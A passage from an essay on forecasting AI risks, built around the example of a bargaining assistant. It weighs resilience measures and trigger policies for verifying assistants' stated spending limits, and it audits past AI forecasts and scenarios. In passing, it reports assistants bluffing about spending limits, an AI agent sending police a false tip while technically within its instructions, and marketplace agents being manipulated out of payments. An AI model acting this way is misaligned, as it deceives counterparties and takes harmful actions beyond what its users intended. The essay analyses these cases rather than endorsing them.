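Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They want resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to become central, and they consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so safeguards inside any one model can't be enough. This is clearly true of bluffing, because a fraudster can use a model whose developer allows it. In the second-hand market, resilience would mean easy refunds, payment on delivery and public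 price histories, which protect people whichever assistant is lying.

Resilience also helps when tests before release are misleading. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. According to oliviahelens's critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the essay also argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. oliviahelens replies that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

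If the critic is right, resilience alone would be a poor defence. It helps with harms that people can survive and repair, but much less with a permanent loss of human control. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences that includes alignment as well as resilience.

### Waiting, acting now or setting a trigger

The developer doesn't need a trigger for the rule against false statements, because the rule costs little, the developer can reverse it overnight, and the main argument for it doesn't depend on a forecast. Measures for the whole market are harder to decide on. Suppose a marketplace is deciding whether to verify every spending limit that an assistant states, to block false ones. Verification would cost $4 million a year. Without it, there is a 30% chance that sellers will stop believing buyers at the start of 2028, which would cost traders $20 million that year. These figures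 and those below are illustrative guesses covering 2027 to 2029.

- If the marketplace waits for the damage, it starts verification in 2029. Sellers are suspicious by habit by then, so traders lose another $10 million that year, and verification costs $4 million.
- If it acts now, it pays for three years of verification and nobody loses trust.
- If it sets a trigger, it spends $1 million on preparing the system and tracking sales. In 80% of the cases where trust would have collapsed, the trigger works in time and the marketplace pays for two years of verification. In the other 20%, the losses are the same as if it had waited. Where trust would have survived anyway, there is a 10% chance of a false alarm, which also costs two years of verification.

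| Policy | Cost if trust would collapse (30%) | Cost if it wouldn't (70%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | $34 million | $0 | $10.2 million |
| Act now | $12 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| Set a trigger | $14.2 million | $1.8 million | $5.5 million |

The marketplace doesn't need a precise probability of collapse, because the trigger has the lowest expected cost for any probability between about 8% and 82%. This range matters because the 30% may be open to an objection that Narayanan and Kapoor make in *AI Snake Oil*. They dismiss estimates of the probability of catastrophe from highly general AI as meaningless, because no past data exist to calibrate them. The trigger's reliability can matter more than the exact probability. If the chance of collapse were 60%, the trigger would be better than acting now only if it worked in time in more than about 62% of cases.

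If refunds and price histories halved the traders' losses, the expected cost of waiting would fall by $4.5 million, to $5.7 million, while the cost of the trigger policy would fall by only $0.9 million, to $4.6 million. These resilience measures are therefore worth most to a marketplace that has no reliable warning.

These totals include everybody's costs. A marketplace that counted only its own spending would expect to pay $1.2 million if it waited, $3.7 million with a trigger and $12 million if it acted now, so it would wait, and the traders would bear most of the loss. Mengesha similarly attributes underinvestment in resilience to benefits that are spread widely and costs that fall on a few. In the terms of Gabriel and colleagues, the company would be gaining at society's expense. The recommendation to set a trigger should therefore go to someone who can also act for the traders, such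 as a consumer protection agency. The agency could require the marketplace to publish the share of sales that assistants handle and to start verification when that share reaches the agreed level.

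## Checking earlier anticipations against events

A marketplace that sets a trigger relies on somebody's estimate of how soon sellers would stop believing buyers. We can judge such estimates partly by checking how older ones turned out, but few people do this. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar complains that it is hard to find a futurist who holds himself accountable for past predictions. RAND researchers write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration", meaning that too few predictions have been settled to show whether events that forecasters call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

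Earlier anticipations often go unchecked because of their wording. No outcome could disprove "Assistants may deepen inequality." Some claims, like Carlsmith's about 2070, can't be proved wrong for decades, and others can be proved wrong only if some condition is met first. Authors also have little reason to check their own predictions, because admitting a wrong one in print is embarrassing and hardly anyone asks them to check.

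The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 (48%) as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret because the predictions don't include probabilities. A forecaster who made only safe predictions could reach 95%, while 20% might be a good result for one who made only bold predictions.

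State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* includes the open prediction that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases made by AI agents. This is a good model for claims about the bargaining assistant because it has a date and anyone can check it by reading the two companies' rules. To be fully scorable, it would also need a probability, say 60%, and a statement of what would change that figure. For example, the probability might be halved if neither company had published a draft by June.

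In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, chose two tasks in each of five areas, one that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. Her logistics tasks were organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests and organising a typical wedding for 100. In August she judged in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the wedding was still clearly out of reach but that the party was unclear. Of the two AI models she had asked to help with the marking, one answered that an agent had probably organised a party without anybody documenting it, and the other that it hadn't happened yet. Cotra had specified the task in detail, but she hadn't said what evidence would settle it. A published log of an agent handling the invitations, the food and the replies would have been enough.

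### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually mark probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If someone gives the birthday party 80%, the score is

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if an agent organises one

(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if none does

Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

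Forecasters can expect their best Brier score when they state the probabilities they believe. Suppose a forecaster considers five events 80% likely, and four of them happen. Answering 80% each time gives an average score of 0.16. Answering 100% to look confident gives 0.20, which is worse, because the one failure adds a full point to the total. The score on a single forecast means little, since an 80% forecast should fail one time in five. Comparing two people is fair only if they answered the same questions.

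Squared errors are not very intuitive, so in March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a version that runs from 0 to 100% and keeps the rankings the same. According to *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, by the forecasting company Good Judgment, coin-flip guesses get 50% on this scale and perfect foresight gets 100%.

### The 2024 report on assistants

Gabriel and colleagues published their report in April 2024, when their examples of the earliest advanced assistants included Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot. Because they set out to identify hazards, an audit can show which ones had appeared by 2026 and which of their statements no event could have contradicted, but not whether they were good forecasters.

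The auditor should define each mark before collecting evidence, because it is easy to find some event that fits a loosely worded claim. Here "borne out" means the expected thing has happened, and "partly" means a substantial part of it has. "Not so far" means it hasn't happened but still could. "Too vague to score" means no plausible event would count against the claim.

Most of the evidence comes from studies and incidents already described, but some of the evidence on misuse comes from the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* records that during 2025 OpenAI's rating rose from low to medium for cybersecurity, and from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model can reach the high level by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

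| Expectation in 2024 | Evidence to December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Dependence:** people may come to rely on assistants emotionally or materially | Some heavy users are deeply attached even to ChatGPT. Lawsuits against Character.AI have produced no finding about cause. Nobody has measured how many people couldn't manage without an assistant | Partly |
| **Bargaining between assistants:** each may serve its own user and leave everyone worse off | Agents have traded with one another in Project Deal and Magentic Marketplace, but assistants with different principals rarely meet in ordinary use | Not so far |
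| **Unequal access:** assistants may give their users abilities that other people lack | Millions of people can use Muse, but stronger models got better prices in Project Deal | Partly |
| **Misinformation:** assistants may erode society's trust in shared knowledge | The claim has no size, date or measure to compare with events | Too vague to score |
| **Misuse:** assistants could help attackers, who could also turn them against their users | OpenAI raised its own risk ratings. In Magentic Marketplace, manipulative businesses captured all the payments of some assistants | Borne out |
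| **Accidents:** assistants may do harm because of badly specified or misread instructions | Claude sent police a false tip under instructions that prohibited logging in but not submitting forms | Borne out |

The two "borne out" marks are less impressive than they look. The expectation about misuse concerns only what assistants make possible, which is much easier to satisfy than a claim about how much damage attackers will do. The report also made a stronger claim about accidents, that the potential for them grows with an assistant's autonomy. Anthropic's comparison of manual and automated approval doesn't settle that, because users chose their own mode.

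The bargaining expectation shouldn't count as a miss, because it is about many assistants dealing with one another, and there aren't enough of them in the same market yet. An auditor should return to it once assistants handle a substantial share of sales. Dependence is harder to judge because people's opinions can look like evidence. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. Many people therefore share the worry of 2024, but their forecasts don't show that the harm has occurred.

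Reporting that the 2024 report was right two times out of six would be a mistake, because the six expectations were selected from a much longer list and someone else might have marked unequal access as borne out. Two people could mark the same claims separately before discussing them, and publish how often they disagreed. They should also look for important events that no expectation covered, since checking only the old list would miss them.

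Some of the vagueness was avoidable. Unequal access, for instance, could have become a claim like this one:

*By 31 December 2028, a trial that assigns assistants at random will find that people with the weaker of two assistants then on sale pay at least 5% more for the same goods. Probability: 55%. A trial with 1,000 purchases that finds a gap below 2% would lower the estimate for later years to 20%.*

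The numbers are illustrative, but anyone could check the claim in 2029. Unlike the vague version, it can fail simply because nobody runs a trial, so the author should say in advance whether that counts as a miss or voids the claim.

### Superforecasters and experts on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and domain experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. By September 2025 it knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes.

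Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have received. Cotra notes that a year later several AI systems got a perfect 42 out of 42.

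One surprise proves little, because 2.3% events happen about once in 43 times. But the Institute also asked about three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and the results beat expectations on all of them. Superforecasters had given these outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Across the four questions, superforecasters averaged 9.7% and experts 24.6%. The questions weren't independent, since fast progress in AI raises every score at once. If they had been, the chance of all four outcomes would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. The superforecasters probably made one large mistake about the pace of AI that affected all four forecasts.

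Optimism about technology in general wouldn't have fixed this, because the same forecasters were much too hopeful about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air by machines in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes a year, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

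The Institute also found almost no correlation between people's short-term forecasting accuracy and their views about long-term risks. So the Olympiad result doesn't discredit the superforecasters who gave a low probability to Carlsmith's later premises, and a good short-term record wouldn't have shown that they were right.

Forecasters have kept underestimating the pace of AI progress. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Institute asked its panel for the longest task that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, on METR's measure. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, below the round figure of 4 hours that Naam uses. The panel had expected progress to take until December to reach that level.

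An online survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 88% | 80.9% |
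| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey's forecasters overestimated one benchmark and were close or too low on the others. They made larger errors on questions about society, where revenue was nearly double their forecast and public concern was less than a third of what they predicted. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on such questions partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer.

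### Gradings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at the leading company early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. The scenario includes many numbers that could be checked later. The group grades each one by its pace, which is how fast the real quantity has moved compared with the scenario. If a quantity rose by 6 over a period in which the scenario had it rising by 10, its pace would be 60%.

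AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress ran at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the scenario, but OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The scenario also predicted agents that companies would advertise as personal assistants, which could order a burrito and ask the user to confirm purchases but would struggle to attract many users. AI Futures Project marked this as correct for 2025, which seems fair, since Muse did not gain its millions of users until more than a year later.

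The headline figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the headline figure averages within categories first. A plain average of the 15 would have been 75%. Combining predictions can also hide differences between them. In a reply to a critic at Second Thoughts, a co-author explained that the 80% score the critic had cited for revenue also included company valuations, which were behind the scenario while revenue was ahead of it.

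In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised its estimate of the pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's. Some of that rise may come from changes in grading, since they had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, and had begun to grade AI's effect on research speed differently. They said their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, which showed no increase in the survey they had chosen. They also found no sign that the Chinese government had brought the country's AI projects together, which the scenario placed in mid-2026.

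Outsiders have checked the scenario as well. As of April, a reader had marked 27 of the 53 predictions in *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, and 22 as still emerging or not yet testable. The success rate is 51% of all the predictions, or 87% excluding those 22. *Checking in on AI-2027* compares one prediction about computer use with results on a newer version of the test and finds that the result came a month late and three percentage points short.

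A pace can be converted into dates. Something that the scenario places 21 months after publication would take 28 months at 75% of the scenario's pace and 35 months at 60%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reason this way to estimate when AI will be so good at programming that the leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI. They get mid-2027 at 75% and early 2028 at 60%. The calculation assumes that the scenario is right about the order of events and wrong only about their speed. That is doubtful, because revenue ran ahead of the scenario while public attention hardly changed.

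Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their forecasts in both directions. They moved their dates later during 2025. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Someone who had graded only their 2025 forecasts might have concluded that they always predict progress too early.

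### The biological anchors model

Cotra's own best-known forecast erred in the opposite direction. In 2020 she estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform society, using several comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs. She combined these "anchors" into a range and estimated when the AI industry would have that much computation, which gave a forecast centred on the 2050s.

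In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concludes that Ajeya Cotra's forecast for transformative AI was about twenty years too late. He is comparing it with newer forecasts, because people still don't agree that such an AI exists. The error in the forecast's inputs is easier to establish because they can now be measured. Cotra expected effective computation, meaning computing adjusted for how efficiently researchers use it, to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the first rate and about 12 at the second.

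Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of chips. Her main mistake was in estimating algorithmic progress, which is how quickly researchers find ways to train equally good models with less computation. She assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%. She relied chiefly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, equivalent to an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered this figure because she thought progress on a narrow, well-defined test would overstate progress towards transformative AI. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image test was easy. Her adjustment therefore made the estimate worse, but even 68% would have been far too low.

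Alexander blames Cotra's single estimate of algorithmic progress for most of the failure. The AI researcher Tom Davidson had already added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When the analyst John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, he got 2030. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. If she had used a wide range instead of a single value, her analysis might have shown how much the forecast depended on it.

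*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this diagnosis. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is wrong by about a factor of two, because some errors cancel out. Five such guesses will typically give an answer within a factor of about five. But the method fails if one guess has no connection with reality, and averaging several anchors can hide that. One of Cotra's anchors was all the computation animals performed during evolution, more than 90% of it by nematodes, tiny worms. Alexander points out that removing the strangest high and low anchors barely changes the result, because they cancel out. The critic replies that an economist who gave equal weight to the Second Coming and an alien invasion might also get a sensible average, but nobody should trust the rest of the forecast.

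The critic is right that cancelling errors don't justify a method. But the model was more than an elaborate guess, because the growth rates were measurable and correcting them brought the forecast close to what most people in the field now expect.

A commenter at Astral Codex Ten raised another possible explanation. Social pressure may have settled the answer beforehand, in which case a higher rate of algorithmic progress would just have led Cotra to change something else until the date looked respectable. The commenter suspected the same of Carlsmith's original 5%. Alexander replied that only one usable study existed, which left Cotra little room to adjust. The commenter answered that Cotra later shortened her forecast through several other changes, so there had been room.

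Nobody can now know what influenced her, but analysts can guard against the problem by choosing their inputs before they see the result. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say they tried to do this, but disclose that Lifland looked at one model's results before setting some of his numbers. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 suggest that a milder version of her earlier error persisted. In August she found that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted in January.

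### Social warnings that overshot

Critics of technology have often made the opposite mistake about its effects on society. Lazar gives three examples. Cass Sunstein in 2001 and Eli Pariser in 2011 warned that the internet and its recommendation systems would enclose people in echo chambers, where they would meet only opinions like their own. Later research found a much more complicated picture. In 2020 Shoshana Zuboff warned that targeted advertising would turn people into puppets of technology companies, but its measured effects are modest at most. After language models became popular, some people predicted that AI-generated text, images and video would destroy democratic institutions, but the effects were much smaller in 2024, when many countries held elections.

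All three warnings overshot, but we can't say by how much because none included a figure. Such errors are rarely measured, but in the survey described by Epoch AI, the median forecaster overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of 3.2.

Lazar attributes the error to inferring a technology's effects directly from its properties, without considering what users do in response, such as ignoring advertisements or hearing the news from a neighbour. Critics of advertising had also believed what the companies told their customers about how well it worked. Someone studying bargaining assistants could repeat both errors by believing a developer's claim that its assistant is a ruthless negotiator and assuming that sellers will not adapt to it.

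However, these results don't justify discounting every social forecast. Revenue also depends on what people do, and the survey's forecasters underestimated it by nearly half, even though they were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. Lazar chose his examples to illustrate a mistake, so they can't show how often warnings overshoot. And the 2024 elections tested the synthetic media of that year, so they can't settle whether a warning about assistants that converse with each voter for months is right.

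### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can also fail to come true because people listened to it. Lazar thinks this happened with warnings that machine learning systems would discriminate against minorities, because researchers exposed the bias early, proposed remedies and campaigned against systems that nobody could repair. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on automated forecasting, uses the statistical term "performative prediction" for forecasts that affect their own outcomes.

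Lazar's explanation may well be correct, but anyone whose warning didn't come true could offer the same one. Suppose an observer starts out 50% sure that a danger is real, and thinks that if it is, a warning has a 60% chance of preventing the harm. If the danger isn't real, there will be no harm anyway. When no harm appears, the observer should lower the probability that the danger was real to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5%

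The absence of harm counts against the warning, though not very strongly. If the observer had thought warnings 95% effective, the probability that the warning was right would be 48.7%, close to the starting point. The more effective people think warnings are, the less they can learn when no harm occurs.

They need to look for evidence that would differ between the two explanations:

- **People who didn't listen.** If the warning was right, discrimination should be worse among organisations that never tested their systems for bias. If those organisations did no more harm than the others, the danger was probably smaller than researchers thought. The comparison isn't perfect, because organisations that heed warnings may be more careful in other ways.
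- **The version that nobody released.** A company may still have the model it had before it corrected the bias. Researchers could run that model on past cases and count how many people it would have treated unfairly. This is unusually practical for software, whereas nobody can replay a city's history without its flood barrier.
- **Records of why people acted.** Minutes or emails might show that a company dropped a system because of the published research. If it had already dropped the system because it was too expensive, the warning deserves no credit.
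- **Timing.** Harm that began to fall years before anyone issued the warning must have had another cause.

An author can make forecasts much easier to check by writing two at the start, one for a world where people act and one for a world where they don't. RAND's researchers recommend conditional forecasts for a related reason, which is that decision-makers who hear only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether their actions would change it. For the bargaining assistant, an analyst might write in 2026 that if a marketplace lets assistants state false limits, there is a 30% chance that most sellers will distrust buyers' stated limits by the end of 2028, and a 5% chance if it bans false limits. Suppose one large marketplace bans false limits and another doesn't. If sellers come to distrust buyers only in the second, the ban probably worked. If they still trust buyers in both, the warning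 was probably mistaken, unless the ban in one market also changed how developers trained assistants for the other.

### Revising the bargaining assistant's specification

After this audit, an analyst should revise the parts of the specification that it affects. The AI Futures Project has a sensible procedure for this, which is to write a detailed scenario, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and then speed up or slow down the rest. If events have left the scenario altogether, the analyst needs a new one.

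Two of the assumptions held constant now look unsafe. The specification fixed payment systems as they were in December 2026, but the State of AI Report expects a card company to make a rule in 2027 about agents' purchases. Such a rule could decide who pays when the assistant buys a bicycle that doesn't exist, so the analyst should let dispute rules vary. The report also predicts that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, without a better model. If that happens, an error rate measured at release would be out of date by the second month, and the analyst should let it fall with use.

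The range for negotiating skill should widen at the fast end, because the tournament's forecasters, the 2026 panel and Cotra all expected slower progress than they got, and *AI 2027* was too fast by only 10% to 35%. These results don't justify a higher estimate of reliability. Cotra thought that weaknesses in reliability and judgement would seriously hamper an agent planning a real wedding. The assistant should therefore keep its $100 limit, and the analyst should continue testing arguments at both 98% and 99.8% accuracy per step.

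The analyst put the probability that a fifth of buyers will have an assistant by December 2029 at 40%, with a range from 20% to 60%. Given the revenue error, a range from 10% to 80% would be more realistic. The analyst might also lower the estimated chance that sellers will stop believing buyers from 30% to perhaps 15%, because warnings of social collapse have a poor record. That wouldn't change the advice to the consumer protection agency, since setting a trigger was the cheapest policy for any probability between about 8% and 82%.

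The ban on false statements doesn't need revising either, because the main argument for it never depended on a forecast. But if the developer adds price comparisons and no user then unknowingly loses money because of a weak assistant, critics will say the problem was imaginary. The developer could prepare for this by introducing the comparisons in a few randomly chosen towns at a time and recording what users pay in the towns still waiting.

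Each revised estimate needs a date, a source that will settle it and the name of someone who will check it. The analyst should repeat the exercise every six months, or sooner if a trigger event occurs. For AI in general, RAND's researchers suggest repeating it once systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. For this service, a suitable trigger would be a rival letting its assistant spend more than $500 without asking. The analyst should keep every earlier version, with its original probabilities, so that nobody can later misremember having predicted what happened.
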